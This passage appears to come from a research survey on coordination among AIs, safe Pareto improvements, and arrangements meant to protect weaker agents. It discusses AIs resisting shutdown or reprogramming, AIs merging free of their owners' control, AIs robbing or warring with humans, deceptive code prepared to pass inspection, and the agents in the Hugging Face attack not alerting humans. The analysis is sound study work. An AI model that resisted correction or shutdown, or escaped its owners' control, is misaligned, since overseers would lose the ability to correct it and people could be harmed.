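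*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. The table shows both players' points, with the first player's points first.

| Choices | Original game | Safer game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
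| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 points on average. But a player who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects 5 points and will refuse the toss. If both players think this, neither swerves and they crash.

In the safer game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have bound themselves to a plan that depends on what they write. The plan uses a third move from the original game, in which the second player concedes, giving the first player 8 points and itself none. The second player would never choose this alone, but it produces a higher total than any other outcome, and the players can share the points. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3 points. If both write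 "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash for real and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average of −2 points each.

The safer game keeps some chance of a crash because both players would dare more often if daring became safe. In the original game, a player who dares gains 2 points if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the safer game, the player gains 1 point or loses 5. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. Players should therefore make the same choices in the safer game as in the original, and whatever those choices are, they do at least as well.

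This example needs a binding plan, a way to transfer points and an outcome valuable enough to make the improvement possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also make deals with outsiders in which payments depend on the result, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the total number of points can vary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at commitments that others can check afterwards, which might suit agents that can't read each other's code.

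### Would agents adopt such improvements?

A change that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it may still be risky for an agent to accept. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied when agents would accept such a change in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their agents submit programs that bargain as they would have anyway, then try to renegotiate if bargaining fails.

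The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, illustrates the idea with two agents bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, the agents make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose to fight for control without the device. They could go further by simulating the war and accepting the result.

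The main danger resembles one that insurers face, since insured people may take less care. If failure would do less harm, an agent may demand more, and its rival will then regret having agreed to allow renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by having agents renegotiate only with those that demand what they would have demanded without renegotiation. Under certain assumptions, their agents choose to allow renegotiation. None of them ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands.

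Some of these assumptions are hard to satisfy. Each agent must be able to check what the other's program would have done in situations that never arose. It must not expect its willingness to renegotiate to make rivals who refuse to take part bargain more harshly. The proof also assumes that no agent can influence others by committing first, although unpublished work from the center suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption.

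The center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements without any help, but earlier AIs or their developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might take the sensible precaution of forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center has also found that today's models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, so it doesn't assume that AIs will understand safe improvements before making commitments that rule them out.

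### Would AIs find it harder than people do?

In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans, and gives merging as one way they might do it. Critics have given several reasons why coordination could instead be harder for AIs than for humans.

One reason is that a program that breaks an agreement can send copies of itself around the world and continue under other names, while a person who breaks one has a body that the police can find. Copying also makes some coordination easier, because copies of a model have much in common from the start, as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But this does little to help two AIs that have different developers and different goals.

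Deception may be a bigger obstacle. A superintelligence would be very good at examining a rival's code, but the rival would be just as good at preparing code to pass. Nobody knows whether the ability to detect deception grows faster with intelligence than the ability to deceive. Building a new AI together avoids part of this problem, since neither side has to trust what the other says about itself. But each side would still have to check the materials and the building site for tampering, and might miss it.

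AIs could also be more alien to one another than people are. People can often guess what another person will find insulting or tempting, but two AIs with unrelated goals might have no such common ground. Their goals might also not be in a form that they could add together, because a neural network does not usually store its goals in a separate place. Dai replies that AIs could combine their goals without writing them down as formulas, by isolating the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and training a successor to satisfy a weighted average of those judgements. He expects AIs that could do this to outcompete any that could not.

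Dai's argument is more convincing for mature superintelligences than for the first powerful AIs, which may be no better than we are at looking inside neural networks. Current models can't merge the way he describes. AIs' ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, so they could spend a long period powerful enough to fight but able to make only some of the agreements they need.

### Who is left out?

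Verification helps only those who can take part in it, and a human cannot publish the code of her brain, let a rival run a thousand simulations of her, or prove that she has just acquired a new final goal. Human institutions are a little more transparent. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld compared laws and constitutions to source code, since other governments can read them and predict some of what a country will do. But those governments can't be sure from reading a constitution how the country's next government will interpret it.

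The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that this need not matter much. He compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect us, we could live comfortably on our savings. Dai answers that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone laws that also covered people.

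People could also lose the benefit of rivalry among AIs, because a merged AI would have no competitor for them to turn to. Safe Pareto improvements do not protect bystanders either, because they are safe only for the players. For example, two AIs could reduce the harm a conflict does to them by moving it to a place where only humans lived.

Dai also sees a difficulty with humans taking part through an AI that represents them. If its owners keep the power to shut it down or change it, the AI may be unable to merge with others that accept no such control, because the successor would have to be both under human control and free of it. The owners' AI would then be at a disadvantage against AIs that could merge. Its owners could let it merge by giving up their control, but they would then depend entirely on how much weight it had secured for their interests in the successor.

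## Which arrangements among unequal minds would protect the weak?

People who cannot join such agreements depend on how power is arranged around them, as do animals, and as would any AIs or post-humans that fell behind the leaders. These groups might live under a singleton, among rival AIs, within a shared system of law, in open competition, or in one of many civilisations scattered through space. In each case we can ask what would stop the strong from taking what the weak have.

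### A singleton

Only a singleton's own goals would restrain it. If it cared about weak agents, it could protect them very well, because it could also stop everyone else from harming them. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton might do no more than guarantee security and be almost undetectable in daily life, unlike a large human bureaucracy. It might also preserve many different societies so that weaker ones could learn from those that did better.

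That variety would help if one society failed, but not if the singleton itself had bad goals. A singleton might also use surveillance and mind control to stay in power forever, so people might have only one chance to get its goals right. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, so the danger may remain even if people avoid the subject. A singleton created by agreement among many parties might share resources more equally than one formed by the winner of a race.

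### Rivals that watch one another

The science fiction writer David Brin thinks competition among AIs would be safer. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is setting them against one another under fair rules, as courts do with lawyers and markets do with companies. He expects that soon only other AIs will be fast enough to catch a cheating AI, so he would reward them for exposing one another's misdeeds, for example with extra memory or processing power. Because the AIs keeping watch would improve along with the ones they monitor, this might keep working long after human regulators had fallen behind.

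The method requires separate AIs of roughly equal strength. An AI that can copy itself everywhere is hard to hold responsible, so Brin would have each powerful AI keep a "soul kernel" in one piece of hardware. Anyone could check the kernel to confirm which AI they were dealing with, and could refuse to do business with an AI that had none. Brin admits he does not know whether this would work, but he made the same general case again in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026).

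Current AI agents provide mixed evidence. None of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face alerted a human, but nearly all were copies of one model, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the others. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even though it wasn't competing with its teammates, so training may matter more here than competition.

Rivals who watch one another closely may still agree to rob someone else. In the winter of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another met in Berlin and set rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any African rulers. The rules were meant to prevent quarrels among the Europeans, and the rivalry gave Africans little protection. Similarly, if one AI robbed people, its rivals would expose it only if they lost something by the theft or someone rewarded them for reporting it. People could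 offer such rewards only while they still controlled something the AIs wanted.

### Shared law

Hanson would rather rely on law than on AIs' values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he describes asking his students what kind of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that remained below people in status. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges.

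Hanson thinks this is the wrong way to choose neighbours. People who let immigrants into their country should mainly want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such neighbours are good to trade with and do not rob anyone. Shared tastes and beliefs matter much less. If robots get what they want mostly by trading, we need not care much what they want. This would still be true in the retirement he compares our future to, as long as the same law covered everyone. A commenter replied that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the most powerful people from cheating, so the law would also have to keep power from concentrating.

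Powerful agents might have selfish reasons to keep such a law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. Agents who want to break this commitment have to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reports them. Each agent they approach risks punishment for joining, or even for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeds, it also shows that a majority can get away with plunder, so many of the plotters have to fear being the next victims.

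Suppose people own 10 units of wealth and AIs own 90, and the AIs could take the 10 without a fight. Doing so might start a struggle among the AIs that would destroy 50 units. The AIs as a group would then gain on average only if the chance of that struggle was below 20 percent. If people owned less, a smaller chance of a struggle would be enough to deter the AIs.

But if the line between AIs and people was very clear, AIs might not expect robbing humans to lead to wider conflict, since it would look like a special case. The essay therefore warns against having separate laws for people and machines, and suggests that a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures would make us safer. Post-humans could protect ordinary people in this way. Unlike Hanson's students, who were ready to draw the line, someone with a half-artificial brain would have a reason to oppose it, because they could not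 be sure which side they would end up on.

The essay concedes that majorities may leave weak minorities alone today partly out of compassion or conformity, which AIs might lack. The number of agents who hold the power also matters. If three agents were as strong as everyone else combined, they could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. It would be easier still if they could verify one another's intentions, because they would then have little fear of betrayal.

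Even a law that everyone obeyed would not preserve people's share of wealth. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that an economy of emulated minds, copies of human brains running on computers, might double in size roughly every month instead of every 15 years. If people began with 10 percent of all wealth and theirs kept growing at the old rate, they would have less than 0.003 percent after a year. They might be as comfortable as before, but they would have far less influence over the law that protected them. To keep up, they would have to own part of the new economy from the start.

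### Rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that existing law makes war between humans and AIs more likely. An AI is now the property of the company that made it. If it shares only 40 percent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI has reason to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, which gives people more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other.

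Threatening the AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people would gain more from breaking that promise as AIs improved. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer treatment. Each deal would make both sides better off, and a war would end this trade.

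With enough trade, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to attack if the other attacks. Suppose each side gets 10 points if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 6 and the victim gets 0. A side should then choose peace if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is more than one third. If trade were less valuable and mutual peace gave each side only 7 points, that chance would have to be more than two thirds.

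People could build that trust by granting rights to AIs that are still too weak to demand them. People would be giving something up, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable. If AIs owned property, courts could also fine them for breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private.

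*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs an inalienable right to own the computing resources they need to exist. It says such rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from people. That protection gives AIs a reason to support property rights even if they no longer fear humans. Others worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict too, and that courts could apply the methods they have developed for those conflicts.

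The main objection is that sufficiently strong AIs could rewrite the law. In the stag hunt, an AI that would get 8 points from attacking, whatever people did, would not settle for a peace worth 7. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for AIs this powerful, and say that whether or not people grant them rights, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely strong to be in this position, because it would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted. They suggest that people could prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. They also expect AIs to keep gaining from trade with people for a long time because of comparative advantage, though only if keeping people alive does not use up the resources AIs are shortest of.

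Rights could also help an AI become that strong, since it could use its wealth to buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay the war, though people would then be less likely to win. This reply depends on their assumption that such an AI would attack. If training had already made an AI peaceful, property might give it dangerous power without preventing any war.

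### Would kind agents lose?

A law against theft and violence would still allow agents to compete, and kind agents might gradually lose even if everyone obeyed it. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations while eliminating every form of being we care about. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy to change which traits helped future beings succeed.

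The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but human values might do better. Parents can hire a guard who uses his strength to protect the children they love. In the same way, people might own highly competitive AIs that earned money and fought wars for them. But kind owners might still lose to unkind ones.

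Some competition, such as an arms race, hurts everyone who takes part, so all of them have a reason to agree to limit it. Carlsmith is more worried about competition that favours particular values. An agent with good values can often gather resources in the same way as its rivals and use them differently at the end. But this does not work against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy could not do the same without giving up what it wanted. It also could not persuade the locust to stop, because the locust wants to burn resources.

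A small advantage could be decisive in such a race. Suppose two civilisations set out from the same place, one at half the speed of light and the other 1 percent faster. The faster one would reach every other galaxy first, arriving at one a billion light years away about 20 million years earlier. If the slower one left a million years before the other, it would be first only to galaxies within about 50 million light years.

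Kindness need not slow an agent down this much, since the agent would give up so little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But Carlsmith mentions other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or stopping to consider whether a plan is right. Rivals can also exploit an agent that cares about fragile biological humans by threatening the humans, and the agent could lose far more that way than by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

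The same pressure could act on post-humans. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares them to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of laboratory RNA that became much shorter by losing whatever it did not need for rapid copying, and outcompeted the original strands. People who can redesign their minds might remove traits they no longer need, and those who keep such traits might fall behind. Even if everyone chose these changes freely, the result could be a world that hardly anyone wanted. In *Earth*, Hanson accepts that competition will keep changing our descendants, including their values. Anyone who relies on their kindness therefore has more reason to worry.

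Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government, strong cooperation among states or a strong advantage for defence could each, in principle, stop this kind of competition. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, at least from locusts. But he finds the necessary control frightening, and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. An authority strong enough to prevent any locust from arising would have many of the dangers of a singleton.

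Carlsmith also allows that a world of locusts might have some value. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. They might also cooperate with one another when it benefited them. He is less hopeful that this would make them kind to the weak.

### Civilisations far apart

If attacking across space is difficult enough, a weak civilisation could be safe without a protective ruler or a kind neighbour. But two writers have argued that spreading into space would lead to more war. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlements on other worlds could become hostile rivals, and that the technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that our descendants on different worlds would develop into different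 species with different values. They would be too far apart for a common government, and each would have reason to fear the others' weapons and strike first.

Distance worsens some causes of war. Two civilisations 10 light years apart see each other as they were 10 years ago and wait 20 years for a reply to any message. If one doubled its power every year, it would be about a thousand times stronger by the time the other saw its present state. So each would find it very hard to check whether the other was keeping an agreement.

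Distance can also protect the defender, because an attacker has to carry its forces between the stars while the defender has a whole star's energy at home. If a fleet crossed 10 light years at half the speed of light, the light from its launch would arrive 10 years before the fleet, leaving the defender time to prepare. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about five weeks. And a one-kilogram object at half the speed of light carries as much energy as a three-megaton bomb, so it may be much easier to destroy a distant planet than to conquer it. That would discourage an attacker that wanted the planet's resources, but not one that only wanted to remove a threat.

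A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, in which case competition from locusts might reduce the future's value by only about a fifth on average. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about war in space. The commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If even a weak civilisation could start it, somebody would have to police every settlement.

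A strong defence also protects tyrants. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. That distance would protect each one from the others, but it would also prevent the others from rescuing anyone who lived under a cruel singleton.

### Deals made before anyone has won

In all these arrangements, weak agents are safer if they make their claims before others become too strong to bargain with. Even selfish parties may agree to share if they don't yet know who will win. Suppose two parties each have a 50 percent chance of controlling 100 units of a resource, with nothing for the loser. The first values its units by their square root, so 100 units are worth 10 to it. The second values units in proportion to their number, so 100 units are worth 100. Without a deal, the first expects a value of 5 and the second expects 50. If they agree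 to give the first 45 units and the second 55, those shares are worth about 6.7 to the first and 55 to the second. Both gain from agreeing in advance, but once one has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

More generally, if the first party has a chance *p* of winning, it will accept any share above 100*p*² units, and the second will give it any share below 100*p*.

| First party's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the second would give |
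|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 units | 50 units |
| 10% | 1 unit | 10 units |
| 1% | 0.01 units | 1 unit |
| 0% | 0 units | 0 units |

If people had only a 1 percent chance of keeping control of the future, they could still trade it for nearly 1 percent of everything, possibly many galaxies, but they would have to make the deal before that chance was gone. The deal also requires at least one party to dislike gambling. Two paperclip maximisers that valued each additional unit of resources equally would gain nothing from it, unless it also prevented a fight that would destroy resources.

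Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the idea to the United States and China, supposing that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each country values every tenfold increase equally. Each would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to competing, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, only about 6,000 would be left, and at 99 percent fewer than 900. Forethought shows that in this model, waiting reduces the gains from an agreement on average, even if one side is already ahead.

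Somebody would have to enforce the deal after one side had become strong enough to break it, and no authority exists above the great powers. They could agree to grow at the same rate, so that each could always punish the other for cheating, but one might secretly develop a decisive technology. Each could hand its weapons to AI systems that would enforce the deal even against their owner, if the other side could verify this. Or they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police them both. Forethought is more hopeful than not about such methods, but nobody has tested them, and governments might find them too strange to trust. Private deals could rely on courts, though most common-law courts would not enforce a promise to hand over income from a distribution of resources that may never happen.

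People who make a deal early might also trade away a claim to the stars before they understand what it is worth or what they want to do with it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent of their future claims, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

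The parties could also agree to renegotiate after a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed a review after 30 years. But a party that had grown stronger could then demand better terms, which would bring back much of the risk the deal was supposed to remove.

These deals do little for anyone outside them. In its general case for them, Forethought assumes they don't hurt anyone else, but two powers that divide the stars between themselves may leave nothing for smaller countries, animals, or AIs and post-humans that don't yet exist. The agreement in Berlin was also a way for rivals to avoid fighting over what they hoped to take.

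### Trading between moral views

Weak agents that have nothing to trade may still benefit if someone else cares about them. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "moral trade" for exchanges that each party thinks make the world better. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to charities that help the poor. Each considers this an improvement, although neither has changed the other's mind.

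Superintelligences could make similar trades on a much larger scale. An AI that wanted paperclips might see an inhabited planet as just another source of metal, while another AI cared a great deal about its inhabitants. The second could give the first a slightly larger lifeless planet in exchange for leaving the inhabited one alone. The inhabitants would be safe without having to threaten, pay or even know about either AI.

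Forethought also describes trades that depend on which moral theory turns out to be right. Suppose Ava thinks a certain theory has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally whether or not it is true, and each will have 50 units either way. Ben could promise Ava all his units if the theory is true, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is false. Ben's expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's from 545 to about 1,040. They would need to agree on who decides whether the theory is true, perhaps a future AI that both trust.

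Such trades might matter less if everyone eventually shared the same values, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that agreement will probably be limited. People with very different moral views value health and wealth today, partly because these are useful for almost any goal, but they may disagree much more about what to do with a galaxy.

Moral trade also requires trust. Paul has to believe Victoria would not have given the money anyway, and each has to believe the other will keep the bargain. Moral trade can also reward threats. An agent that discovered how much others cared about the weak could start harming the weak, or pretend it was going to, so that someone would pay it to stop. Those who care about the weak would then have to choose between paying, which might encourage more threats, and refusing, which might let the victims suffer.
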